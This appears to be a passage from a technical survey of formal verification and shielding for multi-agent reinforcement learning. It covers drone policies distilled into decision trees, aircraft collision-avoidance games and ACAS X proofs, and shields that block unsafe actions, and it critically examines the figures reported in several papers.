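Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, checked drones whose networks also exchange messages. The drones fly on a 20 × 20 grid and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. Each drone can see targets up to two cells away. At every step it sends one of 128 signals to the drones within eight cells, and the drones learn during training how to use these signals. Capturing a target added 10 points to the reward, capturing all three added another 100, and a collision subtracted only 1, so the reward alone gives little reason to expect safe flying.

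Instead of running the networks inside the checker, Farooq and Iqbal replaced them with decision trees, an approach called distillation:

1. They recorded 100,000 decisions of the trained networks over 1,000 episodes.
2. They described each situation by 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the number of drones in range and the signals received.
3. For each drone, they trained a decision tree to predict the network's action from these features. The tree is a nested series of about 1,800 yes-or-no questions, and each path through it ends in an action.
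4. A program translated the trees into PRISM's input language using only whole numbers. For example, the question whether a distance is at most 3.5 becomes the question whether its square is at most 12.

On 20,000 decisions that Farooq and Iqbal had kept aside, the trees for five drones chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for trees that used only the drones' raw observations. Agreement was also lower, at about 85%, for two other types of network whose messages are continuous signals, which Farooq and Iqbal first had to sort into 128 groups.

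No player in this model chooses its actions freely. Chance enters through the random starting positions and through the trees, because the model occasionally replaces a tree's action with a random one to reflect the tree's uncertainty at that point. A model of all five drones would be too large, so PRISM checks collisions for one pair at a time. The other drones become random processes, with probabilities estimated from 1,000 further runs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for all pairs, with 10 pairs for five drones and 21 for seven.

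| Drones | Agreement between trees and networks | States | Total time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.2% | 142,000 | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 97.9% | 1.28 million | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 96.8% | 9.87 million | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

Farooq and Iqbal wrote 18 properties: five for safety, six for progress on the task and seven for cooperation. With five drones, they report that 16 hold, including all five safety properties. The table shows the safety properties and the two that failed:

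| Property | Required probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide at some point | at most 1% | 0.3% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% |
| All drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% |
| The team gets stuck | at most 2% | 0.8% |
| The team always stays connected by radio | at least 90% | 94.3% |
| The team captures all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% |
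| The drones take on different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% |

Some of these results don't fit the published definitions. "Connected" means that every drone can reach every other, either directly or through other drones. Two random cells of the grid are within radio range with probability about 0.34, so a given drone starts with all four others out of range in at least 0.66⁴, or 19%, of runs. These runs violate "always connected" at the first step, so the probability of satisfying it from random starting positions is at most 81%. The reported 94.3% must refer to a different formula or different starting positions.

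The reported results for the progress properties contradict each other. One property, reported as satisfied, requires the team to capture at least three targets with probability 70% or more. There are only three targets and every property covers 200 steps, so capturing at least three is the same event as capturing all targets within 200 steps, which has a reported probability of 43.8%.

One of the cooperation properties, F (found → F aware), is meant to require that the team learns of a target after one drone finds it. Almost every run satisfies this formula at its first step, because "found" is false before the first discovery and the implication is therefore true. The formula should start with G instead of F.

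The 16 out of 18 result is therefore weak evidence. The collision result is stronger, but it assumes that no two drones start in the same cell. Purely random placement would violate this assumption about 2.5% of the time.

### From the tree back to the network

The drones fly with the networks, not the trees. Farooq and Iqbal prove a general bound for this gap. If the tree violates a safety rule with probability p, and tree and network disagree in a fraction ε of decisions, then the network violates the rule within H steps with probability at most

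p + H · ε

The tree and the network produce the same run until they first disagree. After that, their runs may differ in any way, so the bound counts every run with a disagreement as a violation. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the second term is 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge.

For the bound to keep the collision probability below 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, or about one disagreement in 29,000 decisions. Five drones decide at every step, so each tree's disagreement rate would have to be about five times lower still. The trees disagree with the networks about once in 48 decisions. Making them deeper doesn't close this gap, since increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised agreement only from 97.9% to 98.3%.

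The evidence about the networks comes from simulation. In 10,000 episodes, drones controlled by the original networks collided in 0.2% of runs, with a 95% margin of 0.09 percentage points, compared with 0.3% for the tree model. The boundary and minimum-distance results differed by at most 0.6 points. The probability of capturing all targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the model. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two cells, which helps to explain why the collision figures are so close. Farooq and Iqbal list simulated figures for six properties, which don't include connectivity.

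This simulation would have estimated the networks' collision rate without any tree. The tree model is still useful because an engineer can trace which questions lead to a collision, or replace the random starting positions with others and run the check again. But the proof applies to the tree model, and any confidence in the networks comes from sampled runs with random starts. Farooq and Iqbal note that drones that start in a cluster or near the boundary could behave differently.

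The collision probability computed from the model isn't a guaranteed upper bound, even for the trees, because the model uses estimates of how the other drones behave. By the paper's worst-case calculation, errors in these estimates could add 1.68 percentage points to the collision probability for seven drones. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the total would stay well below the limit. They propose using intervals for the estimated probabilities, as in the robust games above, which they expect to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

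### Policies that face an adversary

Two earlier studies checked learned policies in the presence of an adversary, but both fixed the adversary's behaviour before running the checker.

Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, trained a single agent to cross a 6 × 6 grid while an adversary learned to run into it. The agent's policy was a table rather than a neural network. After 2,000 episodes, the two collided in 86% of episodes if neither could see the neighbouring cells, and in about 40% if the agent could. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues then tried several defences and used PRISM to compute how likely the agent was to reach its goal within 100 steps:

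| Defence | Collision rate at the end of training | Probability of reaching the goal in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 40% | 0 |
| Extra reward based on the distance to the goal | 5% | 0.1 |
| Extra reward based on past collisions in each cell | 30% | 0 |
| Choosing the second-best move if the best one leads into the adversary | about 0% | 0 |

The last defence prevents almost all collisions, but the agent never reaches the goal, much like the drone that satisfies reading B by flying home. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues concluded that the agent isn't safe in any of the four cases, but their formulas concern only reaching the goal, and the collision rates come from training runs. The Markov chain's states include the agent's position but not the adversary's, so the adversary affects the result only through what the agent learned from it. A different adversary could produce quite different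 numbers.

*Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) checks trained teams when an adversary slightly distorts what each agent observes. The agents are networks that act at the same time and share a reward. Some versions have a denoiser, another network meant to restore the original observation. The checker runs the distortion, any denoiser and the policy for every state it reaches, so it analyses them together.

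| Failure | No attack | Attack | Denoiser, no attack | Denoiser and attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factory machines work on the same job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| The factory runs out of money | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Not all of three trains arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One of three diners starves, or two grab the same fork | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The denoiser undid the damage in the factory and on the railway. In the diners case, it made failure certain even without an attack. Checking the policy and the denoiser separately could easily have missed this failure.

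The factory's full model has more than ten million states and two billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it after 22 minutes. The chain for the trained policies has fewer than 12,000 states, but checking it took up to two hours and 20 minutes. The method reached its limit at 18 agents.

All these probabilities apply to one method of computing the distortions. The patrolling robot's attacker, by contrast, could choose any attack within its limits. For a comparable guarantee, Gross and colleagues would have had to leave the choice of distortion open, which would have turned the Markov chain back into a decision process with a huge number of actions.

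### Games in which a network does the perceiving

A neural network can also supply an agent's perception without choosing its actions. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) introduced games of this kind with two agents. The environment is described by continuous quantities such as height and speed. Each agent's network sorts these into one of finitely many categories, called percepts, and the percept determines which actions the agent may choose. The networks are a fixed part of the model, and the checker computes the agents' strategies.

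*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two aircraft on a collision course. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Once a second, a warning system in each aircraft issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, which take as input the height difference, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. The pilot then chooses one of two accelerations that fit the advisory, or does not accelerate. Each pilot also has a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which changes at random depending on whether the pilot followed the advice.

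If v and a are the vertical speeds and accelerations of the pilot's own aircraft (1) and the other one (2), the height difference after one second is

h − (v₁ − v₂) − ½(a₁ − a₂)

In one computed example, the first aircraft is descending at 5 feet per second and the other is 50 feet above it, climbing at the same rate, with three seconds left. The first pilot accelerates downwards at 9.33 feet per second squared and the other upwards at 3, so after one second they are 50 + 10 + 6 = 66 feet apart. The gap then grows to 91 feet and then 123 feet, which is enough to avoid a near collision.

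Height and speed are continuous, so the game has infinitely many states and no checker can list them all. But only finitely many can occur within a few seconds of a fixed starting point. Each pilot has three options per second, so the two pilots have nine combinations per second and 9⁴ = 6,561 sequences over four seconds, not counting the changes in trust. In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) build the tree of possible runs and evaluate the networks at every point in it, so they don't need to approximate the networks.

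Yan and colleagues look for an equilibrium with the highest total reward for both pilots. Working backwards through the game tree and picking the best equilibrium at each point can give an arbitrarily bad result, because a choice that looks best late in the game may spoil the incentives earlier on. Solving for the whole tree at once avoids this but quickly becomes too slow. They instead optimize part of the tree while holding the rest fixed, then repeat this with other parts.

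For some starting heights, the equilibrium strategies bring the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than strategies that treat the other pilot as an enemy. This is plausible because both pilots want to avoid a collision. As in the corridor, though, the equilibrium strategies work only if both pilots follow them.

The method assumes that the players know the complete state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) drops this assumption for a single decision-maker. It computes strategies that keep one aircraft out of the collision zone while the other climbs or descends at a constant rate. The time limit is harder to remove because, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether players in such games can reach a target when time is unlimited, even if the games involve no chance. In 2022, the software was still a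 prototype.

### A proof for continuous motion

A theorem prover can handle infinitely many states without listing them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) uses one to verify ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system. It models an encounter as a hybrid game, which combines the pilots' separate decisions with differential equations for the flight paths. One player flies the aircraft that receives the advisories, and the other flies the intruder, which may accelerate up to a fixed limit whether or not this helps avoid a collision.

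The proof uses formulas to describe safe regions, which are sets of positions and speeds. If an aircraft starts in such a region, its pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the intruder does within its limits. Earlier proofs assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. The new one covers vertical manoeuvres and, in one model, limited changes of horizontal direction. Several of the models have no time limit. The formulas contain symbols instead of particular speeds and accelerations, so one proof covers many types of aircraft.

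This is a much stronger guarantee than a probability over four seconds, but it requires the intruder's acceleration limit to be low enough for the other aircraft to outmanoeuvre it. Cleaveland and colleagues explain that no strategy could guarantee safety against a strictly more agile intruder.

The proof provides a test for single advisories, which counts an advisory as safe if every permitted way of following it keeps the aircraft in a safe region. It doesn't show that ACAS X always issues safe advisories. That would mean checking at least half a trillion cases, because the system chooses advisories from a table with more than 29 million regions.

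*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies such a test to a neural network. It takes the safe behaviour from an earlier proof for ACAS X and checks whether a network's advisories always stay within it. The proof covers the motion of the aircraft, so the check only has to cover the network. The check confirmed that "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe in about 20 minutes each. It also found an unsafe case, in which the network's output switches from an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more to one to descend at that rate. Unlike the decision trees, this method gives a proof about the network itself, but an expert first has to prove which behaviour is safe.

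### Testing instead of checking

A trained team can be tested without a finite model or a proof. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) presents DisQ, a method for finding starting positions from which a trained team performs badly. DisQ works for agents whose networks estimate the total future reward of each action. Agents that share a reward should have roughly similar estimates of how much the team will receive. If one agent's estimate is 100 points and another's is 20, at least one is wrong, and the agents may be about to choose conflicting actions.

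DisQ takes each agent's estimate for its best action and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents. It first does this for 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold that the total exceeds for about one starting position in ten. After that, it runs an episode only if the total for its starting position is above the threshold. Rejecting a position takes only one evaluation of each network and no simulation.

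The experiments covered four environments with two to six agents. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was among the lowest 5% for random starting positions. The best results came from a task in which one agent describes a landmark and the other has to find it. Random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes (5%). DisQ, combined with a genetic algorithm that varies the starting positions, found 1,008 in 4,444 (23%). The genetic algorithm alone reached 11%.

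In other cases DisQ made no difference or did harm. When three agents with a shared network had to spread out over three landmarks, the genetic algorithm had a failure rate of 21% alone, but only 6% with DisQ. DisQ didn't help in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, because the starting positions have little influence on the outcome.

This kind of testing can handle environments far too complex to list state by state, and the networks run exactly as they would in use. But a low failure count doesn't prove that untested episodes are safe. DisQ would also miss some failures even with more episodes. In the zombie game, between 63% and 85% of failures, depending on how the agents were trained, never showed a large disagreement at any step. With two agents and two landmarks, separately trained agents disagreed in most failures, but only 22% of failures had a large disagreement at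 the start, the only point where DisQ checks for one.

Reward doesn't reliably show whether an episode broke a safety rule. Among the separately trained pairs, 48% of the failed episodes contained a collision, but so did 22% of the episodes that counted as successful. To test a rule such as G ¬collision, a tester would have to replace the reward threshold with a monitor that records every violation. Gross and colleagues note that the selection method would work unchanged with such a criterion.

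## Shields that block unsafe actions while agents learn and act

A shield blocks actions that would make a violation of the safety rule too likely. It can protect an agent both during training and afterwards, whereas checking a finished policy comes too late for an agent that learns by trial and error and may crash many times before training ends. The shield uses probabilities from the same value iteration on the product game that gave the drone's probability of staying safe.

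### From values to allowed actions

A shield keeps the number that value iteration computes for every action in every state, instead of only the best number in each state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of breaking the rule within the horizon if the agent takes that action now and then plays as safely as it can. In a game, this probability assumes that the opponents act throughout to make a violation as likely as possible. The shield allows the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold.

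For the drone with a horizon of one step, the probabilities of staying safe (1 minus the risk) are:

| Distance and reading of the rule | Move closer | Keep place | Back off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A or B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2, A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2, B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At distance 1, the vehicle can make a collision certain if the drone moves closer or keeps its place, so the shield can allow only backing off. With a risk threshold of 0.1, the shield allows exactly one action at each distance under A (no collision and no loss of view). Under B (no collision), it allows two actions at distance 2 and all three at distance 3, so the drone can still learn which to choose at those distances.

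A shield that checks only one step ahead can allow actions that make later steps unsafe. Under B, it lets the drone keep its place at distance 2, although an approaching vehicle then reduces the distance to 1, where every further step carries a risk of 0.1. Over ten steps, this drone stays safe with probability 0.387 instead of the 0.736 it could have guaranteed. A shield with a ten-step horizon compares these two probabilities and blocks "keep place" if it requires a safety probability of at least 0.7.

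Engineers can apply a shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces a blocked action with an allowed one. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort learning because, after a replacement, the agent observes the result of an action it didn't choose.

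### When no action passes

With a risk threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks every action the drone could take at distance 1, including staying in place. In Pranger and Könighofer's tool, the shield then allows the actions with the lowest risk, which here means backing off. The drone can continue, but the threshold no longer limits its risk.

Without a horizon, this fallback is useless for the drone because every action has risk 1, so all actions tie for the lowest. The shield would then let a drone at distance 1 fly straight into the vehicle.

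### Forbidding risk and limiting it

The original shields allow an action only if it leaves the agent a way to avoid violations with certainty. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, recall that such a shield has two desirable properties: it makes every agent safe, and it never interferes with an agent that is already safe. But if most useful actions carry a tiny risk, the shield may block almost every action.

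A risk threshold for each action doesn't limit the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent takes three steps. At each of the first two, it chooses between a harmless action and one with a 0.1 risk of disaster, and the third step has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. If the total risk may be at most 0.2, one risky action is acceptable, because it gives a total of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. At each of the first two steps, the shield computes the risk as if the agent will play safely from then on, gets 0.19 and allows the risky action. An agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 0.271.

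The shield therefore has to take earlier choices into account, but even then it may not be possible to meet both requirements. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield that is safe and never interferes with a safe agent. Suppose a fair coin sends a robot left or right, each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit is 0.5. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one side is within the limit, but a robot that would take it on either side crashes with probability 1. When the robot is on the left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. A shield that allows both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a robot that is within the limit.

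A shield can still fix the choice in advance, for example by allowing only the left shortcut. Heck and colleagues build such shields by starting with one that allows only the safest actions and going through a log of the agent's earlier choices. They allow a logged choice if the worst behaviour the shield would then permit stays within the limit. The shield can also allow more choices during use, but only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow the left shortcut in runs that go left and the right one in runs that go right, and the robot would always crash.

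They tested the shields on models with a single agent and no opponent. In one, a drone delivers goods on a 13 × 8 grid and can crash into other drones. An agent trained only for reward crashed with probability 0.24. The table shows its crash probability with each shield, and the share of its choices that the shield allowed:

| Shield | Crash probability, limit 0.05 | Choices allowed | Crash probability, limit 0.2 | Choices allowed |
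|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids all risk | 0 | 21% | 0 | 21% |
| Threshold for each action | 0.001 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built during use | 0.049 | 25% | 0.160 | 54% |

With a limit of 0.2, the threshold for each action blocked nothing, and the agent exceeded the limit. The shields that Heck and colleagues built kept the agent within the limit and still allowed more than half of the choices, but they needed more computing resources. In this model, the shield built during use checked about 700 choices per second and used about 430 megabytes of extra memory, while the shield that forbids all risk checked 2,700 choices per second and used 2 megabytes.

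### A tool for games with opponents

Pranger and Könighofer's tool, TempestPy, computes shields for stochastic games as well as for single agents. It connects a shield generator based on the model checker Storm to the standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies:

- a model of the environment in PRISM's input language
- the safety rule, which for a game is an rPATL query that names the coalition to protect
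- the risk threshold
- a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model

The model can leave out everything that doesn't affect the rule, but writing a good model takes expertise, so Pranger and Könighofer also provide a set of small grid worlds for which the program generates the model automatically.

In one of these, the agent has to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the number of falls low from the start of training, while an unshielded agent continued to fall in even after it had learned to earn a reasonable reward. In another, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield had a threshold of 0 and allowed for any move by the adversary, which actually followed a patrol route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal without being caught, but the unshielded one never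 learned to avoid the adversary reliably. Each result is an average over five training runs.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield enforces the chosen threshold whatever the environment does. This is true for a threshold of 0 if the agent starts in a state where it can avoid all risk. With a positive threshold, the shield limits only the risk of each action, and the risks can add up, as in the three-step example.

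The tool computes all the risks once, before training. Pranger and Könighofer give no running times, but they note that the computation lists every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

### One shield for a team or one for each agent

A central shield for a team receives each agent's proposed action and blocks unsafe combinations. In the corridor where two robots meet, it blocks only the two combinations in which both take the same side. It can be exact because it checks the whole combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents with five moves each have 625 combinations, and twelve have about 244 million.

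Separate shields avoid this growth by giving each agent its own list of allowed actions. If the agents can't communicate, every combination of actions from these lists must be safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows the drawback with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the highest reward with (1, 0). A central shield allows all three safe combinations. If each separate shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both allow only 0, so the team can't choose (1, 0).

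Better lists can't fully solve this. Lists that permit both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also permit the unsafe (1, 1), so separate shields must block at least one safe combination. In the corridor, cautious separate shields allow nothing, because neither side is safe against every move of the other robot. The robots need to communicate or agree in advance on who takes which side.

### Shields that merge and split

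Xiao and colleagues, whose rule G ¬collision came up earlier, use communication, but only where agents are close together. Older separate shields each monitored a fixed part of the map. An agent at the border had to wait, because its shield had no information about the other side and rejected even harmless moves. Xiao and colleagues attach the shields to the agents instead and repeat these steps:

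1. Group the agents by position.
2. Give each group one shield, merging shields when agents approach each other and splitting them when they move apart.
3. If a group has changed or its shield has expired, combine the automaton for the rule with a model of the group's surroundings and solve the resulting game for the next k steps.
4. Replace unsafe actions with safe ones, and subtract a penalty from the reward of any agent whose action the shield replaced.

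On small grids with four agents, fixed and dynamic shields both prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. Dynamic shields also worked with continuous positions, where the researchers couldn't compute the older shields in advance. When twelve agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks, a learning algorithm with a penalty for collisions averaged 38 collisions in testing. With dynamic shields, it had none and earned a higher reward.

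Looking k steps ahead is enough only if the agents can still stay safe after those k steps. A vehicle that needs six steps to brake can pass a five-step check and then have no safe action left. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, and the number of combinations it must handle grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Promises between agents

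Adalat and colleagues let agents agree in advance on a contract, which gives each agent its own safety formula in LTL. Together, these formulas must imply the rule for the whole team. In the example with two agents, agent 2's formula could require it always to choose 0. Agent 1 may then choose 0 or 1, so the team can play (1, 0) again.

Agents may rely on each other's promises in a circle, so it would be unsound to check each shield separately by assuming that the others work. A program therefore checks the whole contract at once. It builds a monitor for each promise and runs all the monitors alongside the model. It then looks for a set of states in which it can give every agent a non-empty list of allowed actions, such that no combination of these actions leaves the set or breaks a promise. If the game starts in this set, the agents can act without communicating, provided that each can work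 out its current list from its own observations.

Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. During training, a selection algorithm tries them out and increasingly chooses those that have recently brought the team the most reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so safety doesn't depend on its choices.

In one of six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner's shield has to keep it away from the doors, because the others might step off their plates. If they promise to stay, the runner can pass. Separate shields without promises can't enforce this rule or the rules in two other environments. In the environments where ordinary separate shields also worked, teams with contracts earned rewards close to those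 of a centrally controlled and shielded team.

The search for contracts takes a lot of computation, with up to 12,001 candidates in the largest cases, of which at most 390 passed. The method also forbids all risk, so it can't yet handle a rule that only has to hold with probability 0.95. The proof holds only if every agent obeys its shield, which a hostile vehicle would not do.

### Agents that see only part of the scene

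Promises are harder to use if agents don't know what situation they are in. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study robots that observe only nearby cells and can't communicate. The user specifies the shield in a small language of processes instead of LTL. The basic instruction names a set of permitted next states. A specification can chain such instructions, repeat them and branch on the current state. A compiler then works in three stages:

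1. It turns the specification into an automaton.
2. It builds a global shield, which finds the joint actions that lead to permitted states and selects the largest set of them that separates into one list per robot.
3. For each robot, it builds a local shield that keeps track of every situation consistent with the robot's observations so far. The local shield allows an action only if the global shield would allow it in all these situations.

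Memory matters most for robots that observe nothing. Their observation never changes, so a shield without memory would have to give them the same list of actions at every step. In an example with two such robots, the specification prescribes three successive states that bring both to their targets, and the local shields only have to count steps. A shield fails when it has no action to offer that is known to be safe. Yang and Yoshida used PRISM to compute the lowest and highest probabilities of a shield failure and of an unsafe state, over all the choices the robots could make. All four probabilities were 0.

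They also compared two general specifications on random grids. The cautious one requires only that the next state is safe, and its shield looks for actions that suit all the possible current states at once. The permissive one has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so it has to reconcile fewer states. These are the results on 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, where each robot picked at random from its allowed actions:

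| Robots | How far they see | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 0.727 | 0 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 cells | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2 cells | permissive | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
| 2 | nothing | permissive | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3 | – | none | 0.969 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 1 cell | cautious | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 1 cell | permissive | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |
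| 3 | 2 cells | permissive | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |

Both shields prevented every collision, but the cautious one did so largely by making the robots stand still. With the permissive shield, most pairs of robots reached their targets if they could see far enough. With three robots that saw only one cell, it failed in 41% of runs, meaning that it offered a robot no action. Such a failure isn't a collision, but a real robot would still have to do something.

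Sometimes the missing information doesn't affect safety. In *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2021) consider a delivery UAV that must never collide with a balloon or leave its visible range, which is reading A of the drone's rule. The UAV doesn't know exactly where it is in the city, but it always knows the balloon's relative position. Carr and colleagues therefore compute the safe actions in a small game with only relative positions, then plan the delivery using only those actions. On a 25 × 25 grid, the safety game had 48 states and took less than a second to solve, while planning the route involved 165,529 states and took 51 minutes.

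This separation requires that the balloon's moves affect neither the UAV's location nor its reward, and that the UAV fully observes everything the rule mentions. The paper also contains a mistake that makes its printed formula trivially true: the formula forbids only being out of range and colliding at the same time, which can't happen. The text makes clear that each is forbidden, so the formula should use "or" instead of "and".

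If hidden information affects safety, the shield has to account for every state the agent might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces this work by splitting the model into connected parts and computing their shields in parallel.

### Computing the shield on an abstract model

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, use an abstract model to shield three robots that collect flags in a building with security cameras. The full game has about 820 million states. The abstract model merges states in which the same propositions are true, and one abstract action, such as going to another room, may take many real steps. The researchers generated 1,000 joint policies for this model and checked them with Storm, which found only one that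 met the limits on the probability of being caught. The shield then kept the robots within this policy while they learned the detailed movements.

The guarantee carries over to the real game if the real and abstract models are stutter bisimilar. This means that every state in either model has a partner in the other where the same propositions are true. Whatever the agents can do from one state, they must also be able to achieve from its partner, with the same probability of reaching each group of states. The number of steps may differ, as long as the other model can reproduce any changes in the propositions along the way.

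Because the step counts may differ, the guarantee doesn't cover formulas with "next" or a deadline. For example, G ¬collision has the same probability in both models, but F≤20 landed may not, since 20 abstract steps could be 200 real ones. El Mqirmi and colleagues also use a looser condition for the shield, which lets robots finish their abstract actions at different times. It preserves fewer formulas, but these still include formulas about a single robot and simple "always" and "eventually" rules.

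For safety, the abstract model assumed that the cameras always had a direct view. Under this assumption, the second robot's probability of being caught was 0.297, just below the limit of 0.3. The measured figure after training was 0.118, but the shield was off by then, so this describes the learned policy in tests and isn't a guarantee.

### Lost reward

A shield only removes options, so it can't raise the best possible reward and may lower it. But learning algorithms rarely find the best policy, and a shield can prevent many failed attempts. El Mqirmi and colleagues repeated the training without a shield, ending an episode whenever a robot left the chosen abstract policy, which happened in 61% of episodes. Afterwards, all three robots reached the goal with probability 0.829, compared with 0.838 for those trained with the shield.

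Performance depends heavily on how cautious the shield is. When Yang and Yoshida trained two robots on 3 × 3 grids, robots with the permissive shield reached their targets most often, even more often than robots trained without a shield. With the cautious shield, trained robots did only slightly better than robots that moved at random.

### When the model is wrong

How well a shield prevents unsafe actions depends on how accurate its model is. If the drone's model left out the possibility that a move fails, backing off at distance 1 would appear to have no risk, and even a shield that forbids all risk would allow it. The real drone would collide with an approaching vehicle with probability 0.1 each time it backed off at that distance.

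Xiao and colleagues tested dynamic shields with a neural network that had learned how the agents move. With eight agents, the share of steps without a collision stayed above 90%, which was better than without shields but could still mean a collision in almost one step in ten. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model can build up and weaken the guarantee.

It is safer to build the uncertainty into the shield. Pranger and Könighofer suggest replacing doubtful probabilities with an opponent's choices, which protects against the worst case but may block many actions. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sets of possible transition probabilities for a single agent, much like the interval games above. An LTL formula must hold with a required probability even under the worst probabilities in these sets. If the sets come from enough samples, the shield is safe in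 the real environment with high confidence. In experiments, the agents' rewards improved as more samples made the sets smaller.

The paper also proves that its shield admits every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the sets, and no others. The impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues applies to shields that receive only the path so far and the agent's choices along it, so it does not contradict this result. If the robot at the coin toss had to declare beforehand on which side it would take the shortcut, a shield could allow either plan and still block taking the shortcut on both sides.
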